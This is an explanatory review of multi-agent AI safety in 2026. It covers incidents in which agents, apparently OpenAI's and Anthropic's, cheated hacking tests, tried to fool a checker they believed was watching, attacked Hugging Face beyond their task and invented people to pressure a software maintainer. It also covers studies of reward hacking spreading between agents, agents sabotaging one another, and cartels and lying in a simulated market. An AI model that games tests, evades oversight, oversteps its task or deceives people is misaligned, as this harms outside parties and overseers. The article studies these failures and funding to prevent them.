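In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to produce it. OpenAI accepted METR's count of the attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

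The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. The trouble began when agents with these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store. One left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting, and by 13 July they had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

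The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they believed a checker would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they set out to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the checker worked. OpenAI was not using such a checker, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed.

METR reported that one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and that agents developed rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing one another's plans. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment that might help the rest, occasionally after other agents pressured them. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

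Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. METR describes one that refused because it judged the activity malicious. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 cited information about the scoring as a reason and 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group.

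METR did not check those classifications closely. The transcripts were so long that it had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident were copies of Sol, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it. The other agents were copies of an internal research model, which METR could not question. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR wrote that the removals did not affect its conclusions except where the report says they did.

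### Mythos 5 and the borrowed accounts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and according to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

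One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts. Anderson presents the pressure on the maintainer as part of this coordination, but AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained effort by one agent. The incident is therefore mainly evidence about what a single capable agent will do to finish a task, although agents helping one another was a smaller part of it.

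AISI had deliberately left the agents' internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible, as many of OpenAI's tasks really were. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI could not tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

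### What the group added

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws four lessons from the three incidents. The first is that safety often does not carry over from individual agents to groups, as the proof about off-switches had shown in theory. In the Hugging Face attack, agents justified continuing by noting that their peers were doing the same, and used methods others had shared.

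He cautions that the agents that met on the message board may have been unusually easy to persuade, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. He also calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and had not explained how much alignment training the models had received.

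METR's report, published on the same day as Anderson's article, supports the caveat. The group did not create the agents' willingness to cheat, which came first. But that willingness does not explain why so many agents moved from cheating on a test to breaking into another company. Most of them joined the attack after others had started it. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that a way in worked, and the share then rose rapidly to more than 90 percent.

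To measure the group's contribution, OpenAI would have to run the same agents on the same tasks while preventing them from communicating. Nobody has published such a comparison for the Hugging Face attack, but researchers have made similar ones in experiments.

### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by writing code that tricked it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

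When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each agent's code and whether it was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the change came from the team instructions rather than from teammates. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents in teams did. Agents were much more likely to copy cheats that other agents had actually written (48 of 84) than cheats that the experimenters had written (11 of 84). Crediting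 a cheat to a teammate made less difference. All 84 agents copied a cheat credited to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

So the agents were probably responding more to what the system seemed to permit than to pressure from their peers. Interaction still matters in practice, because most agents would come across an accepted cheat through other agents' work. Rejecting a cheat was not enough to stop it from spreading, because the rejected code still showed other agents how to pass. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

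Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. He planted one cheat in each network and marked nothing as accepted. After one round 11 percent of the agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 percent did. When honest agents posted warnings, the figure stayed at 12 percent. All 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule on the next problem. In a smaller experiment, though, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat broke the rule again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record.

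Warnings are the most promising remedy for this cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But warnings have to come early, because once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that training a single model well can stop cheating from spreading, which supports Christiano's side of the old dispute. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats. He also planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

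### When safety is nobody's job

A team can also do worse than its members without any member setting a bad example. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which the task described as fatal if missed. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and sending one home costs $500. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

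No program could both catch 95 percent of the sepsis cases and stay within the budget. The test group had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95 percent target means treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14, so it misses at least half of the cases even if it never treats a healthy person. The agents therefore had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

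In some runs one agent built the whole program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents that used the same model as the manager. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. The order changed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from the model's ability or from a test on one task.

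Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they found that it would harm patients, they tried to fix it less often. On the sepsis task, the average gap across the five models was about 24 points. It fell to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

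The same model made safer choices alone, so the harm came from the way the agents worked together. The programmers obediently kept to the parts they had been given, which is often what people want from an agent.

The team also compared remedies. Neither group chats nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the whole system's safety requirements, and one programmer became responsible for safety, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this combination brought the agent teams back to the range of a single agent. It also worked on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which still fell 8 points short. Few multi-agent studies had tested a remedy against alternatives, though this one covered only Claude models with a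 common goal.

### One assistant for everyone, or one each

Most of the early agendas were about agents like Ana and Ben's assistants, which have no common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closest to testing that situation with current models. In its 77 scenarios, several users made requests that competed for a shared resource, and either one agent served them all or each user had a separate agent. Critch and Krueger would call the first arrangement multi/single delegation and the second multi/multi.

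The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result in three of the four settings. The separate agents could send messages or leave comments for one another.

| Setting | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers queuing to add code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
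| Patients seeking urgent appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip in which one user had a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Most of these failures look more like miscoordination than selfishness. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 users, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the group bookings, the user's agent nearly always told the others about the special request, but the agent that placed the order had seen the message only about half to two-thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings and blocked each order until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73 percent of the reruns succeeded for Opus 5, compared with 46 percent without it, so the rule accounts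 for roughly 27 points.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value overall, so a score for the whole group can hide that some users lost their work.

Better instructions raised the clinic teams to 95 percent for Opus 5 and 92 percent for Sonnet 5, above the single agent in both cases. But this requires someone who can give every agent the same instructions. A clinic or a booking site might manage it, but two rival companies might not agree on them. The companies may also refuse to share one agent, because it would see both their secrets. Paliskara and colleagues accept that a team leader or common guidance will not always be available.

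### Turf wars and truces

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more direct clash, which Anthropic based on something it had seen in real use. Anthropic told three copies of a model to each rewrite the same program in a different language. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours at a time.

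Every model tested soon took the other agents' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage them. Agents locked one another out and disguised their own programs to protect them. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, although some agents locked the others out first and apologised later.

The clash required more than one agent, and it arose because their instructions were incompatible. But the way they fought is partly a single-agent problem, since a well-behaved agent should ask a person before disabling a stranger's account.

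In several runs the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their claims. This resembles the remedy in Clifton's agenda, where two countries use a trusted simulator to decide who gets a disputed territory. One agent tried to exploit a familiar weakness of this approach by looking for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own side. The losing agents also abandoned what their users had asked for. Good settlements between agents will sometimes require that, but the users may want a say.

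Another Anthropic experiment better isolated the effect of working in a group. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and the facts they all knew favoured the wrong one. Each agent also knew something the others did not, and together these private facts pointed to the right choice. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models between 17 and 36 percent.

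### A thousand copies

Anderson's second lesson is that copies of a model tend to fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 percent chance of going wrong on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents go wrong each day, which a security team might handle. If all the agents respond to the same situation in the same way, none go wrong on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 go wrong on the other day. The average is the same, but in the second case the company may never see a small failure before the large one.

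Anthropic found examples of such uniformity. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for a limited service sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. Copies of a model can fail together without communicating, so isolating them would not always help. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from a different family.

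His third lesson, that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members, has less support. He argues that agents with ambitious goals need allies more, that such goals are more likely to spread within a group, and that groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. But he admits that the agents in the Hugging Face attack kept to the modest goal of passing their tests. He points out that OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board without detecting it, and that agents later set up another. METR's account suggests that these agents reinvented the idea rather than continuing an earlier group's work. They came from new runs, and the one that opened the main board did not know about another board opened five hours earlier.

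Fourth, training against one kind of failure may encourage another. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent helped make them defer to one another in the attack. Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to do well in business, and Claude then lied and formed cartels in a simulated vending-machine market. This behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Developers may therefore have trouble making agents that cooperate with colleagues, refuse to conspire and resist dishonest agents without becoming dishonest themselves.

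The three incidents mostly involved copies of one developer's model working for one organisation. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and AISI and the hackers each ran their own. The early agendas, by contrast, mainly concerned agents that serve different people. It is unclear whether agents from rival companies would help one another as readily as OpenAI's did.

### Warnings and events

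The table compares some of the main warnings from 2018 to 2025 with the evidence available by December 2026.

| Earlier warning | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People will get past safeguards by splitting a harmful job among agents | Happened in the espionage campaign |
| Agents will cooperate against their operators' wishes | Happened at OpenAI, and on a small scale at AISI |
| A group will have abilities that its members lack | Probably happened in the Hugging Face attack |
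| A group will develop goals of its own | Not seen; the attackers still wanted to pass their tests |
| Agents will hide messages in ordinary-looking text | Shown in tests; the attackers' messages were readable, but in a place nobody was watching |
| Agents with different goals will fight when a settlement would be better | Shown in Anthropic's experiment, which it based on behaviour in real use |
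| Agents for different users will fail to coordinate | Shown by Paliskara and colleagues in simulations |
| Capable agents will make threats and race to commit to them | Not tested in any of these experiments |
| Competition among automated companies will push people out of the economy | Not tested |

Some of these warnings were quite specific, so they count for more than a few correct guesses from a long list of dangers. "Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security" described both rogue swarms and attacks split among agents before there were public reports of either. The forecast that general progress would fix miscoordination has been less accurate. Newer models were better at making truces and pooling what they knew, but the most capable model had the largest gap between team and single-agent performance on the sepsis task.

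The incidents do not settle the argument between Critch and Christiano. OpenAI's agents cheated and attacked a company unrelated to their task, so Christiano could reply that better alignment of each agent would have prevented both. Critch was more worried about agents that serve their own principals well and still do harm together. Paliskara and colleagues found some of this in simulations, but the best real-world example is still the German petrol stations.

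## 2025 to 2026: new money and what AI developers test

On 11 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, five organisations offered researchers up to $10 million to study the safety of AI agents that interact in large numbers. They were Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the British research agency ARIA. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind acknowledged that most safety tests examine models in isolation and that researchers lack the tools to predict when a large group of agents will suddenly behave in a new way.

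### What $10 million buys

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* let applicants request up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million, to spend over one or two years. The $10 million would pay for 10 projects at $1 million each, 33 at $300,000, or 38 at about $260,000, the average of the Foundation's first 12 research grants. The fund will therefore probably support between 10 and 40 projects, provided the funders find enough good proposals, which the Foundation had struggled to do in 2024.

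The funders planned to name the winners in autumn 2026. By 26 October the Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced any on its blog. Applications closed on 8 August, three days after OpenAI revealed at a security conference how its agents had coordinated their attack. Few of the proposals can have taken much account of those details.

The call's first priority is to build realistic environments for testing groups of agents, because other methods are hard to compare without them. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes environments in which leading models would interact for long periods, with realistic tools, memories, budgets and ways to communicate. Earlier experiments used simple games or simulated social worlds. Researchers would also have to work out when people should trust a simulation's results.

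Realistic experiments with many agents are expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent costs $5 a day to run. A thousand agents then cost $150,000 for a month, and comparing ten versions of an experiment costs $1.5 million, more than the largest grant. Schmidt Sciences suggests using smaller models trained to imitate the leading ones. If these cost a twentieth as much, the comparison costs $75,000. But a smaller model may not show the behaviour being studied. In the sepsis experiment, for example, a large gap appeared with Mythos Preview that researchers would have missed if they had tested only the weaker Sonnet 4.6.

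The call also covers how a group's properties depend on its size and structure, and whether a group can act like a single agent with its own goals. Some existing definitions of such a group can't be used in practice because they require more observations than anyone could collect.

The funders also want people to test the infrastructure that agents rely on. Schmidt Sciences thinks protocols such as A2A, which lets agents built by different companies communicate, tend to be designed with usefulness ahead of security. A protocol is hard to replace once many companies have adopted it, so the funders favour strengthening existing protocols over inventing rivals.

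Ana and Ben's restaurant bookings show why familiar safeguards may not work for agents. A restaurant can refuse a customer who keeps cancelling, but if Ana's assistant gets a bad reputation, she could delete it and start an identical copy with a clean record. Software also makes new solutions possible. Ana's assistant could hand the task to a small program that can only book one table, and let Ben's assistant inspect the code. If Ben's assistant did the same, and each program ran only if the other did, both users could get their 3 points. The call includes conditional commitments of this kind as a research topic.

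Its last priority is overseeing agents already in use, which includes detecting collusion, tracing a failure to the agents that caused it, and limiting how fast agents can act when a network becomes unstable.

The call is better evidence of outside interest than the Foundation's earlier grants, but less so than the list of five partners suggests. Google.org belongs to the same company as Google DeepMind, where two of the Foundation's trustees, Dafoe and Thore Graepel, work, according to the Foundation. The three papers that inspired the call came from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Foundation. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA are the clearest newcomers, but the announcements do not break down the $10 million by partner, so the new donors' share is unclear.

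### ARIA's larger programme

ARIA also has its own programme, with a budget of nearly £50 million. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the programme aims to let AI agents negotiate, make agreements and check one another's claims on people's behalf, in the digital and physical worlds.

ARIA's (2026) call for proposals offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million. ARIA planned to fund four to six teams to build software tools, and three research centres and four to twelve further teams to do fundamental research. Its *Funded projects* lists seven projects on tools and mentions two theory teams, but gives no amounts. A Cambridge team embeds watermarks in robots' movements, and an Edinburgh team works on the security of new protocols for agents. The theory teams' subjects include models that produce a proof with each answer, so that others can check the answer without trusting the model.

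ARIA had first tried out some of these researchers on short projects. It funded 14 such projects between December 2025 and February 2026, and it lists the leaders of three of the seven tool projects among the people who ran the short ones.

The larger awards probably came in the second half of the year. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists only one new Scaling Trust contract above £25,000 signed between April and June 2026, which was for £27,800 to support community building. ARIA also planned a further £10 million call shared between Scaling Trust and another programme, Safeguarded AI.

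Scaling Trust centres on the Arena, a physical site in Britain where agents will run small organisations. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run the most successful organisation, and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The prizes will total several million pounds. Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine experiments, is one of the builders. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

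If the Arena works as planned, it will be closer to real commerce than the lakes and matrix games of earlier experiments, and its agents will serve competing teams. But it is hard to say how much of Scaling Trust is safety research. Secure agreements between agents would help Ana and Ben, but could also help build the economy without people that Critch and Krueger feared. ARIA treats cheaper negotiation and new kinds of market as benefits in themselves.

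### Smaller grants and a change of course

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, accepts proposals on multi-agent security year-round. It awards between $4.5 million and $5.5 million a year across all its subjects, usually in grants of $10,000 to a little over $300,000, according to its *Request for Proposals*. One of the eight people it names as grantees in this area works for the Cooperative AI Foundation. One listed project is on hidden messages and manipulation between agents, but some projects are only loosely about interaction among agents, such as one to improve a web application for workshops in which officials and researchers explore how AI might develop.

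The Cooperative AI Foundation published five new grants in July 2025, worth about $570,000 in total, and had made four more that it had not yet published. Several of the five deal with conflict. Uppsala University received money to measure how well AI systems could coerce others, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received money to study how interaction among AI agents might affect international security. The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating how models acquire unintended goals such as spite. A project at Harvard will test AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises, first in invented scenarios and then with working negotiators. The Harvard project fits the Foundation's wider aim of helping people cooperate, but its main subject is not interaction among AI agents.

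The Foundation's staff grew from an average of six in 2024 to at least 11 in May 2026, including three research analysts. Its support for students has become less generous. It chose 14 new PhD fellows for 2026, but fellows who start in 2027 will not get help with tuition or living costs. They will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*. Fourteen fellows would cost about $106,000 a year, plus event travel and some equipment, probably well below the cost of the 2024 fellowships.

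Applicants for the new fellowship must work on problems that involve several agents or cooperation. Projects in which all the agents share a goal are less likely to be selected, because the Foundation believes the most important failures happen when goals differ. This preference directs money away from miscoordination among a single company's agents, a problem the company has its own reasons to fix.

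The Cooperative AI Foundation advertised for its first chief executive in spring 2026. In the advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, the Foundation wrote that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected, and that its activities, research priorities and even its understanding of cooperative AI might have to change. The new leader would also have to find a wider range of donors, a sensible goal for a charity that had depended almost entirely on Macroscopic. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that the Foundation chose Brigit Goebelbecker, who had spent two years at the UK AI Security Institute while it grew from dozens to hundreds of staff. Goebelbecker started in October.

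AI companies hire people from the field too. In mid-2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced that Niklas Lauffer, a speaker in its series for fellows, would join Google DeepMind after a PhD at Berkeley. Lauffer studies adversarial training, in which one agent learns to make another fail in order to expose its weaknesses. In a cooperative game, the easiest way to make the other agent fail is to ruin the game for both, which teaches the other agent nothing. His work prevents this by requiring the adversary to keep acting rationally. One appointment is weak evidence of a trend, and companies also want such researchers to make teams of agents more productive.

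### A share between 9 and 68 percent

The British government's Alignment Project, led by AISI, is a useful comparison because it funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, regardless of how many agents are involved. By February 2026 it had about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to a government announcement quoted in Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*. The project had launched the previous summer and awarded its first grants that February. By that timetable, the $10 million call was not late in October.

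The table compares the Alignment Project with the two new multi-agent programmes. It converts $10 million to £7.5 million and rounds Scaling Trust's budget to £50 million.

| How to count Scaling Trust | Multi-agent safety | All programmes counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As general research | £7.5m | £84.5m | 9% |
| Leave it out | £7.5m | £34.5m | 22% |
| As multi-agent safety | £57.5m | £84.5m | 68% |

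So the share depends mainly on how one classifies a single programme. The lower figures are probably more accurate for AI safety as a whole, because the table leaves out AI companies' own safety teams and the largest general donors. But some Alignment Project grants may deal with groups of agents, which would raise the share. All these figures are for money promised. Nobody can calculate the share of money awarded until ARIA publishes the size of its grants and the other funders name their winners.

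### What markets leave undone

The funders of the $10 million call expect market forces to solve some multi-agent problems and want to pay for work on the rest. Market forces can leave a problem unsolved when the damage falls on outsiders. Suppose a failure involving several companies' agents would cost outsiders $1 million and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $20,000 a year, so a $5,000 test that prevents it is well worth the price.

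If the companies do not have to pay for the damage, none of them has a financial reason to buy the test. If two companies would split the cost of the damage, each expects to lose $10,000 a year and would save money by buying the test on its own. If ten companies would split it, each expects to lose only $2,000 a year and would rather leave the test to another company. In that case liability is not enough, and the companies also need a way to share the cost of the test.

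Some evidence fits the funders' expectation. Customers want agents that can complete large tasks together, so companies already train agents to work under a coordinating agent. Any booking service could also profit from Paliskara and colleagues' rule that an agent must read its messages before ordering. Identity checks may also fit, because a shop that takes orders from agents loses money if it cannot tell whom they represent.

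Commercial pressure can also create problems. Anderson points out that agents trained under tight limits on message length may develop messages that people find hard to read. If developers reward each agent for its contribution to the group's success, agents may exaggerate their work or hide it so that others can't take the credit. Adding an AI grader to penalise this may teach agents to do it less visibly. A company might not notice any of this while its product still worked well.

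The cartels that Claude formed in the vending-machine market raised prices. Higher prices benefit an agent's owner, so competition gives the owner no reason to object. But a test had linked the harm to customers with Anthropic's own model, so Anthropic could correct the behaviour by changing the training. This is a good argument for the call's emphasis on test environments. They may be worth funding even when the funder has no remedy to offer, because companies can be slow to correct faults that nobody can trace to them.

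### Tests before release

Anderson reported in August 2026 that the system cards AI developers publish with their models contained hardly any tests of agents in groups. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of what groups of agents could do. The only other multi-agent test he found in system cards was Vending Bench Arena, Andon Labs' competition between vending businesses.

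Hammond and colleagues had described a similar gap eighteen months earlier, so little had visibly changed. The change was also more in testing what groups of agents can do than in testing how they behave. For instance, counting the software flaws a group can find does not show whether it will attack another company to pass an exam. Anderson's finding covers only cards published by 26 August, so Anthropic, OpenAI or Google may have added such tests for later models.

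Companies may do more testing than their system cards suggest. Anthropic published its experiments on turf wars and group decisions separately from its system cards. Its August 2026 risk report also covered models that misbehave only in certain situations. Anderson found the report generally thoughtful but believes it underestimates the danger that many copies will go wrong at once. Still, testing is most useful when a bad result can delay a release, which is not the role of a separate research paper.

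Developers could start by comparing a team of agents with a single agent, as Srinivasan and colleagues did. A company could do this on its own for every new model. Testing a new model with the rival companies' agents it will interact with would be harder, since each company keeps its next model secret.

### What governments ask for

*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, August 2025) reported that government AI safety institutes were starting to develop ways to evaluate interactions among agents. The clearest published results so far are modest. The Australian institute's study was guidance for organisations, and AISI discovered only by accident that agents in its hacking challenge had helped one another.

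The European Union has gone further, at least in writing. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, who both work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, call its code of practice for general-purpose AI the first governance framework to acknowledge risks from multi-agent interactions. They say it makes clear that companies have to reduce these risks throughout a system's life. The Foundation helped draft the code, so they were partly assessing their own organization's work. They also expected European standards to replace the code by 2027, so the Foundation may have to get multi-agent risks included a second time.

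Anderson's search a year later is a rough check on the code's effect. If the code had led companies to test groups of agents regularly, some results should have appeared in system cards. There was little public sign of a change, though companies may have reported other tests to regulators in private.

In September 2026 the Foundation published a memo based on a workshop it had held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises its five requests:

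- standard identities for agents, and registers of models, so that people can trace who is responsible
- tests of how agents behave with other systems, including conflict and collusion
- constant monitoring, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do
- ways to report incidents before they grow into larger failures
- liability, insurance and purchasing rules that reward responsible behaviour

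The request for automatic containment looks reasonable after the Hugging Face attack, since the agents' message board became busy within hours. Insurance could help with the cost-sharing problem, because an insurer that covered all ten companies in the earlier example would save $20,000 a year in expected claims by paying for the $5,000 test. But no government has to follow the memo's advice.

At the end of the same month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #83*, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and have an internal team oversee those controls. They also agreed to outside assessments and a board committee that receives the findings. None of the four commitments specifically covers interaction among different companies' agents, and the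 accord makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely".

The part of the accord most relevant to multi-agent safety may be a promise outside its four commitments, that the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety thinks the accord may let them do so without breaking antitrust law. Delaney and colleagues had named antitrust as a reason rival developers might not test remedies together. The worry is realistic, since Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have already been sued over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of their products. If the accord offers some protection, the companies could use these meetings to arrange tests of how their agents interact before customers use them together.
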